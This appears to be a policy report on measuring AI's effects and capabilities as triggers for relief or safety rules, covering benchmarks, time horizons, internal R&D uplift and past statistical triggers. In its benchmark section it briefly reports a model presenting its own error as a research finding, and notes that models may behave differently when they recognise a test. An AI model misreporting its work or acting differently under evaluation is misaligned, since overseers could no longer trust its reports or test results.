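Employment data directly measure the harm that a relief trigger responds to. Massenkoff and McCrory prefer unemployment to job adverts because an unemployed person wants work and doesn't have it, while a fall in adverts for one job may accompany a rise in adverts for another. That makes unemployment a reasonable basis for general income support. A programme for people starting their careers would need a different indicator, such as the rate at which young people find jobs, because the national unemployment rate can stay at 4 percent while their prospects get worse. Such a programme wouldn't necessarily need to identify AI as the cause. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* argues that young workers' difficulties are real even if AI turns out not to explain them.

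Limiting relief to harm from AI would be much harder. If the government set the threshold at a 15-point gap between the most and least exposed occupations, the raw ADP estimate of 17.9 points would trigger relief, but the education-adjusted estimate of 9.1 points would not. Someone would also have to decide which occupations count as exposed. If that ranking used records from Claude or ChatGPT, the companies that own those records would help determine which workers qualified.

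Employment data are a poor basis for a safety trigger. Employers in Denmark, France and the United States could buy largely the same models, yet the measured effects on jobs differ. Much of that variation must therefore come from differences in adoption, demand, management and measurement methods.

The effects on employment also come late. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026 and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI. Those firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the following three years. The models responsible could have been on sale for years before such an effect showed up in payrolls.

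## Do benchmark scores predict useful work?

A model's benchmark score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Developers can run a benchmark as soon as they have trained a model, long before the model could affect anyone's payroll. But a model can score very well on a benchmark and still be of little help to people at work.

### Why single tests wear out

A test is saturated when the best models all answer nearly every question correctly, so it can no longer rank them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI, saturated quickly. By January 2026, all models combined had solved 17 of its 48 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). Later that year, a single model scored 98 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within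 two years of release.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, estimates how much information a benchmark loses as scores approach the maximum. In its simplified model, a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 locates a model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to within 0.75 points either way, while a score of 95 percent locates it only to within 4 points. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, those errors equal 18 days and about three months of progress.

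Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, argue in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that saturation is less alarming than it seems because researchers can write harder tests. But legislatures work more slowly. A law that used a FrontierMath Tier 4 score as its trigger in January would have needed a new test before the end of the year.

### How ECI puts many tests on one scale

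ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and combines them using a method that education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics. Each model has a capability *C*, which is its ECI score, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. A model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

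A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The test's slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point, so a test with a steep slope is very informative for a short time and then saturates.

The method estimates each test's difficulty from the results instead of setting it in advance. It counts a test as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model as capable if it does well on hard tests. These definitions depend on each other, but many models have taken several of the same tests, so a computer can search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results.

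Here is an example with two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.15:

| Model's ECI | Score on an easier test (*D* = 140) | Score on a harder test (*D* = 165) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 82% | 10% |
| 160 | 95% | 32% |
| 170 | 99% | 68% |

Suppose one model took only the easier test and scored 82 percent, and another took only the harder test and scored 68 percent. Epoch AI can work out that the second model is 20 points more capable, despite its lower percentage, because other models took both tests.

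A ten-point gain always multiplies the odds of success on these tests by about 4.5, but its effect on the score varies from 4 percentage points (95 to 99 percent on the easier test) to 36 (32 to 68 percent on the harder one). Its effect on work also varies. The same gain could make a model useful to one employer and change nothing for another whose tasks were already easy for the model or are still far too hard.

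Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have no natural zero or unit. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI chose to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. Percentage comparisons are therefore meaningless, and a model with 160 points is not 7 percent better than one with 150. The index also doesn't measure hours of work saved or danger, even though its scores have roughly tracked revenue in the past.

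A single score also hides differences between skills. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall, 166 points to 164, but trails it on software engineering, 164 to 167. The problem is worse when people are on the same scale. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single ranking of people and these models can't be accurate for both kinds of task.

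Scores can also change after publication. Fable 5.1 had a score of 166 in Epoch AI's October 23 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026), but Lee gave it 164. Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as new results arrive, and in November it also changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better. If a law had set its threshold at 165, the same model would have been above it in the newsletter and below it in Lee.

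### Tests built from paid work

Many benchmarks use tasks that a computer can grade, which leaves out most of what people do at work. Several research groups have therefore taken tasks from real jobs and asked people to judge the results.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine large industries. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief, and supplied the files needed to do them. Graders from the same profession compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of comparisons, and for GPT-5.2, released that December, in about 71 percent. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) uses GDPval to argue that even an expensive, carefully made benchmark is a poor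 leading indicator of automation, since the economic effects were still muted after models reached expert level.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human graders compare each result with the work of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. When the index was launched in late 2025, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of projects, or six. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent (about 38 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5.

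A 2026 study from MIT, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked workers to judge AI's answers to more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was gradual and spread across many kinds of work. If this trend continued, the researchers expected models to reach success rates of 80 to 95 percent on most text-based tasks by 2029, although only at a minimally sufficient level of quality.

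These three tests gave success rates of roughly 48, 2.5 and 65 percent for models available in the second half of 2025. The models were similar, but the tasks and standards were very different. Writing an acceptable memo from supplied documents is far easier than delivering a finished animation that a client will pay for. If a law took effect when AI could do "half of work tasks", the MIT result would already have triggered it, while the Remote Labor Index result would be far below the threshold.

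A benchmark's usefulness as a trigger also depends on which occupations it covers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI research. A relief trigger needs broad coverage closer to GDPval's, because the people who need help could work in any industry. The fields Kan and colleagues chose are more useful for a safety trigger, even though those fields employ few people.

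### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR records people's times on a range of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results.

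People often misread time horizons. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at half of ten-hour tasks, but it can't necessarily work unsupervised for ten hours or be trusted with every shorter task. Suppose it also succeeds at 80 percent of two-hour tasks. If the same curve holds for shorter tasks, it would be 95 percent reliable only on tasks of about 20 minutes, and 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about three minutes.

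Time horizon estimates also become imprecise when models can complete most of the test tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is four doublings above the bottom, which is 16 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

The same thing happened with a separate set of tasks that models must do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the model's time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, because the model had almost saturated the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers behind those tasks had predicted that such time horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028.

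Longer tests are one remedy. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR developed to measure how well models can complete long programming projects on their own. But such tests are expensive to build, and finding out how long a person would need for a project of several weeks takes a lot of skilled labour.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

The clearest comparison between benchmark scores and ordinary work comes from Epoch AI. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI tasks from his job, and it failed all of them. The organisation then put together 11 tasks from across its work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as employees do. Staff graded the results by hand against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A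 model that met every requirement would be ready to take over the task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first results for six models in October. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met the standard for an employee, although two of them had the highest ECI scores of any model.

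In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models instead of recognising its own mistake. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

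Hong and colleagues count a 65 percent result as a failed task, because a manager would have rejected it or sent it back. A simple calculation shows why partial success can be worth so little. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
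| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the chance of a perfect result at 65 percent would be higher than 1 percent. Even so, a model's average score could improve steadily for years while it completed almost no tasks without help, and then the number of tasks it could take over might rise very quickly. A government that tracked only completed automation would get little warning of that rise.

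Fable 5.1 succeeded at one task, making a basic chart, which it could usually do acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI therefore removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Removing mastered tasks makes sense for an organisation that wants to know what AI still can't do, but it makes the test a bad trigger. The average score can stay at 65 percent while AI takes over more and more of the work. A trigger would need to keep those tasks and use a much larger sample than 11 tasks from a single research organisation.

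### Context, checking and long days

Much of the difference between a test and a job is context. GDPval gives a model the relevant files, while an employee often has to work out which files matter, whom to ask and what their boss wants. Employees also get better with practice. Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game repeatedly to see whether they improve too, and found little evidence that they did (*Our latest benchmark suggests AI struggles to learn from experience*). A model that doesn't learn from experience might keep making the same mistake at work unless somebody wrote down the correction for it.

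Then there is the cost of checking. Suppose an analyst takes four hours to write a report. AI produces a draft with probability *p* of being good enough, and if the draft is bad, the analyst has to start again. The expected time with AI is

checking time + 4 × (1 − *p*) hours.

With *p* at 65 percent and one hour of checking, the analyst spends 2.4 hours on average, a saving of 40 percent. With the same model and success rate but three hours of checking, the average rises to 4.4 hours, which is longer than the task takes without AI. Checking time may be part of why AI spread so early in programming, where automated tests do much of the checking.

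AI agents can quickly become more reliable at simple work while still failing at harder work. *From Simple to Impossible* (2025), from the Technology Policy Institute, tested AI agents on collecting data for research. In a year, Claude models' failure rate on the simplest task fell from 76 percent to 4 percent, but no agent succeeded at the most complex one. More detailed instructions didn't help much.

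That was a year ago, and the newest models can manage much longer stretches of work. In December, EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reported on a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, in which responsibilities changed and agents had to follow company rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the others completed less than 20 percent. Failing three days in ten might still deter employers. But the best model completed more than three times as many days as most of the others, so an indicator based on the typical model would have understated what the best model could do.

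### Is the gap closing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A verifiable task has an answer that a computer can check, such as a proof or a program that must pass certain tests. Developers can have a model attempt millions of these tasks and reward it for right answers. Doing the same for a research plan or a marketing strategy costs more, because experts have to read the results and may disagree.

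Benchmarks may systematically overstate useful capability because the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are also the easiest to train on. If so, scores should rise faster than performance at most jobs. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology reports in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that open-ended research is still difficult for the best agents. It calls the findings tentative and plans to test more cases and newer models.

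The reply is that AI is improving at open-ended work too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He still finds important areas where it does much worse than people, but says these gaps no longer come from simple errors or invented facts and are harder to describe than before. Hong and colleagues also expect AI to reach the standard for one task after another, as it did with basic charts.

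On the Remote Labor Index, the odds that the best agent would complete a project rose roughly sevenfold between the index's launch and July 2026, a period of about eight months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best agent would complete half the projects by early 2027. Two results are a weak basis for a forecast, and the agents in July also had better supporting software, so the improvement didn't come from better models alone. Still, growth this large is hard to reconcile with the view that agents aren't improving at open-ended work.

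Kapoor and colleagues could still be right. Both kinds of performance can rise while the gap between them grows, as long as performance on verifiable tasks improves faster. For a policy trigger, the gap's predictability may matter more than its size. If useful work reliably followed benchmark scores by a year, a government could allow for the delay. So far, the delay seems to vary greatly between kinds of work.

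### What could go wrong with a benchmark trigger

Epoch AI warns that models may have seen similar or even identical questions in training, which would inflate their benchmark scores. Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on questions like those in the benchmark, which may do little to make it more useful.

Evaluators can defend against both by keeping questions secret. Epoch AI holds back 20 of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, although OpenAI commissioned the set. Sarma and colleagues also recommend writing new questions every month, generating some during the test, and putting independent organisations in charge. But secrecy also stops outsiders from looking for bad questions, which is a real concern. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it classed one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

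Results also depend on how much evaluators are willing to spend per task. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach its leading score of 65 on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It also produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. With a limit of $5 per task, it would probably have scored lower. Tools, prompts and supporting software can also change the result.

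A threshold has to specify the budget and tools the model gets, and the right choice depends on the threshold's purpose. An employer won't pay $500 for AI to do $100 worth of work, so a test meant to predict job losses should use ordinary commercial budgets. A criminal group or a hostile government might pay $500 for a way into a bank's computers, so safety tests should give the model generous budgets and the best tools available, or they will underestimate what an attacker could do.

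Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so their results may not carry over to real use. Success in a test is also stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. A model that breaks into a well-protected system during a test has that ability, whereas a failure may only mean that the evaluators chose the wrong prompt or stopped too soon.

Still, evaluators can run benchmarks before a model is released, which they cannot do with any economic indicator. A regulator with access to a new model could learn within days whether it had passed a threshold, while the developer could still add safeguards or hold it back. Benchmarks also work on models that earn nothing, which can include open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months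 earlier.

To use that advantage, a regulator needs its own access to unreleased models, because companies' internal scores may not be comparable with public ones. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of ECI with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its scores don't match the public scale. Under the June executive order, developers decide whether to give the government early access.

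The gap between verifiable and open-ended work is also less of a problem for some safety triggers than for relief triggers. An attack on a computer system either works or it doesn't, so a cybersecurity test can come close to the harm it is meant to predict. Helping someone make a pathogen is harder to test, because it takes laboratory work that evaluators can't safely reproduce in full. Job losses are harder still to predict, because they depend on thousands of open-ended tasks and on what employers decide to do. Evaluators will still have to keep writing harder cybersecurity tests, because GPT-6 Astra has already scored 100 percent on one, ExploitBench.

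## What can be seen of AI that is used only inside the companies that build it?

A model that a company uses only internally leaves almost no trace in sales, usage counts or national statistics, even while staff use it to build the next model. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on what the company discloses.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". At first only a handful of organisations had access. By early June Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026), and on June 9 it launched Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, at twice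 the price of its Opus models.

Anthropic's own researchers had Mythos Preview by March, when the company polled them about its effect on their output. So for about three months, one of the most capable models in the world was helping to build AI while the public couldn't buy it. An observer in mid-April would have had these figures:

| Indicator | Latest figure in mid-April 2026 | What it could show about Mythos |
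|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate | First quarter, from leaks and company statements | Almost nothing, since customers were paying for older models |
| Anthropic's public accounts | None until October 26 | Nothing |
| Census survey of firms | Late March | Nothing, because it counts any use of AI |
| Payroll employment | March | No detectable effect |
| GDP | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Nothing |
| Industry accounts | 2024 | Nothing |

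You and Bye link Anthropic's very fast revenue growth that spring to coding agents that were already on sale, so the growth would probably have been much the same without Mythos, even though it might have looked like a warning. The first official estimate of economic growth for the quarter in which Anthropic announced Mythos came out at the end of July, about seven weeks after Fable 5 went on sale.

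Outsiders learned what Mythos could do because Anthropic told them and let some of them use it. In the first weeks, it found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Outsiders can count vulnerabilities once they are published, but they would have nothing to count if a company used such a model only for its own research. Withholding Mythos also delayed the spread of such capabilities only briefly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, based on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI was already offering a version of GPT-5.5 to the public.

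Gaps between releases can also make steady progress look like a leap. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on September 30. Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash series was more than seven months old and had 30 points, while the best Flash model listed had 41. But Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

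### What does eight times as much code mean?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of that code, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

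Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated in July how much this increase would speed up research. His simplest formula is

*U* = *M*^β.

*M* is the increase in code, here a factor of 8, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. *U* is the researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 is as useful as having researchers do every part of their job twice as fast. The formula gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This is much smaller than 8 because Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the job, such as deciding which experiments to run.

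The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between code and other work. Kwa tried other values, and the answer hardly changed:

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets easier. Only an enormous speed-up in coding could then produce eight times as much code, and that speed-up would also free many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase.

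The estimate depends much more on β, which Kwa admits he is unsure of. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.7 if β is a quarter, exactly 2 if it is a third, and 4.8 if it is three-quarters. If Anthropic's researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding, the formula therefore gives reason to doubt that extra code alone has doubled their output.

Kwa also has to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, his estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this too lowers his estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa settles on about 2.5, partly because he thinks AI helps with other tasks too.

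His colleague Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. Rush suggests that AI's code may be 1.5 times as wordy as human code and that about half of it may have very little value. The real increase in code would then be closer to 2.5-fold, and the simple formula would give an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also questions which people the figure covers. Anthropic divides by the number of people who have contributed code in the past 12 months, so the average can change when salespeople start coding or occasional contributors stop.

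Rush's objection is especially serious for a trigger. If a law set its threshold at an uplift of 2, the same eightfold increase could count as above or below that threshold, depending on corrections that only Anthropic has the data to make.

### Why faster researchers may not mean faster progress

AI research also needs computing power, so progress can speed up by less than the researchers do. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

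speed-up in progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. This roughly fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress.

Anthropic has set its own threshold at that doubling. By Greenblatt's rule, crossing it would require researcher uplift of 3.5, and Kwa thinks AI would first need to automate more than 90 percent of coding. The threshold excludes the effect of extra chips. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, progress would already be about five times as fast when the company crossed the threshold. A safety trigger meant to give society time to prepare should therefore measure the total pace of progress as well as AI's share of it.

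Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Yet AI completed 91.3 percent of the company's code changes as of September, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). People still had to set the direction, correct the work or rewrite parts of it in 88.1 percent of changes.

AI can write nearly all the code without speeding up research very much. Suppose it takes 20 days to test an idea: five to write the code, 11 to wait for chips and run the experiment, and four to analyse the results. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, they take 0.9 days instead of nine. But the wait and the experiment still take 11 days, so the project takes 11.9 days and is only 1.7 times as fast.

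On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, though it can also mean AI that builds its successor alone. AI could help a great deal in these ways without raising the overall pace above its trend. The pace may also have changed in the two months between the statements. The October finding is better evidence about the pace because it addresses the whole research process, but neither statement lets an outsider calculate uplift.

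The share of changes that AI made almost alone, 11.9 percent, is the more useful of the two DeepMind indicators because it can still rise a long way, while the share of code that AI writes is already close to its maximum. However, DeepMind counts a change as autonomous if people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions, so an engineer could raise the figure by putting several instructions into one message.

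### Trials and staff surveys

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether a developer may use AI for each task. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers took about 20 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. That the developers misjudged their own speed still matters, because most newer evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

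METR's follow-up found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this estimate was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join a trial that might forbid them to use it. Kwa writes that developers now want AI so much that METR couldn't run a new trial.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours, and AI cuts half of them to 30 minutes. The true uplift is 200 hours divided by 125, or 1.6. If she keeps 40 of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the trial to be sure she can use AI on them, the remaining 60 tasks take 120 hours without AI and 105 with it. The uplift measured in the trial is then only 1.14.

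Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement. In Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was "somewhat lower". The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their real uplift was about 2.8, the same as in Kwa's simplest formula. This could easily be a coincidence, since Anthropic's staff know the tools much better than METR's developers did and may misjudge a large gain differently from a small one.

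### From an uplift of 2 to an uplift of 20

The AI Futures Project relies more on uplift than on revenue to predict Automated Coder, its milestone for automating software engineering. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one is the extra output that AI makes possible. The project's simplest method assumes that this number doubles at a steady rate.

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The extra output therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

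log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

| Date | Uplift minus one | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3 |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5 |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9 |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17 |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20 |

The doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

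If staff always exaggerate the extra output by the same factor, the doubling time will still be right, but the starting point will be too high. The same method gives an uplift of 20 in the spring of 2030 if it starts from 1.04, the bottom of METR's range, and in September 2027 if it starts from 4. Estimates of the starting point also differ within the field. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for coding is lower than Kwa's 2.5 for a researcher's whole job, although AI should help most with coding.

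A safety trigger based on uplift could still give useful warning. On Kokotajlo's path, uplift would reach a threshold of 5 about 11 months before the milestone, or eight months before if the doubling time were 3.6 months. That is long enough to bring prepared rules into force, but probably too short to write and pass new ones. The warning could be shorter, because growth speeds up as the milestone approaches in the project's full model.

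### What could companies report?

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* lists three ways to estimate how much AI research is automated: grading transcripts of real work with coding agents, running trials and asking staff. A regulator could ask companies for any of these, or use records they probably already keep.

A company could report the share of its computing power that runs AI agents on its own research, separately from the shares for training and for customers. Cloud providers meter this capacity, so a company would find it hard to hide a large amount. But the share could rise just because sales fell, or stay flat while agents did far more research. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found, the same spending could soon buy many times as much research.

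Research output per person is a more relevant measure, but someone has to define output. Lines of code are a poor choice because companies can encourage staff to produce more of them with AI. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55 percent of code changes in some groups by late 2025. Counting experiments has a similar weakness, since an agent can run many that nobody needs. The compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability would be a better measure. An evaluator could check it by training two small models, one with last year's methods and one with this year's, although some of the improvement would come from people's ideas.

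The time from an idea to a tested result doesn't increase just because AI writes longer programs. Experiment logs record when a run starts and ends, but a company could make itself look slower or faster by changing when it logs the idea. The company should report the time spent on coding, waiting, running and analysis separately. Otherwise a chip shortage could hide a tenfold speed-up in the rest of the work, as in the 20-day project.

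Regulators could also repeat a fixed test on each new model. Anthropic, for example, asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This test covers only work with a clear goal. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. When researchers had chosen well, models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the answers, so a regulator would want human experts to check a sample.

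### Who would check, and what would companies object to?

California already receives summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, and it could ask for these measures in the same reports. Cloud providers could confirm the compute figures. Checking the other measures would require evaluators with access to logs and staff, perhaps the outside assessors in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The evaluators could survey employees anonymously, without the company seeing individual answers.

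Some policies would need faster access than a quarterly report provides. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a newly trained model for AI research. The period would start when training ends, so nobody would have to estimate uplift. However, inspectors would need to see which models the company's researchers were using during that period.

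Companies would probably object that the figures are trade secrets. Rivals and investors who knew how much compute a company had moved from customers to research could guess when its next model was coming. Companies may also cite security. Google gave "safety and security reasons" for withholding details of its training data from an academic transparency index, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. A regulator could keep the figures confidential and publish only whether each company had passed a threshold, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator, as they do with the government's classified cyber tests.

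A company that measured uplift carefully could also trigger duties that a rival avoided by keeping poor records. This is a strong objection, and the regulator could meet it only by prescribing how uplift is measured and requiring every large developer to measure it that way.

Public statements have made it harder for several leading companies to refuse all disclosure. Anthropic has publicly asked who should be told if recursive self-improvement begins. Its co-founder Jack Clark published a statement, signed by chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calling for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that a credible pause would need an agreed trigger and someone to judge whether a company had met it. It also warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer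 who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. American reporting rules alone could not reveal such work in a laboratory abroad.

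## What happened when other policies were tied to economic statistics?

A trigger can fail because of how its rule is written, even when the statistics are reported honestly. Unemployment insurance, bank regulation and labour law have used statistical thresholds for years, so their results can be studied.

### Extended Benefits: help that stops while unemployment is high

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Since 1970, a programme called Extended Benefits has added 13 or 20 weeks in states with high unemployment. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* sets out its triggers:

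- Every state must add 13 weeks when its insured unemployment rate is at least 5 percent and at least 120 percent of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years.
- A state may also choose to add 13 weeks whenever the insured rate reaches 6 percent, whatever it was before.
- A state may choose to use the total unemployment rate as well. It then adds 13 weeks at 6.5 percent or 20 weeks at 8 percent, if the rate is also at least 110 percent of its level in the same period of either of the previous two years.

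The insured unemployment rate is the share of the covered workforce claiming regular benefits. The total unemployment rate comes from a household survey and includes people who don't claim benefits.

The comparison with earlier years, called the look-back, limits help to states where unemployment has recently risen. It can also end that help too early. Suppose a recession raises a state's total unemployment rate from 4 to 9 percent, and the rate then stays there:

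| Year | Unemployment rate | Lower rate of the two previous years | Current rate relative to it | Extended Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 100% | Off |
| 2 | 9% | 4% | 225% | On |
| 3 | 9% | 4% | 225% | On |
| 4 | 9% | 9% | 100% | Off |

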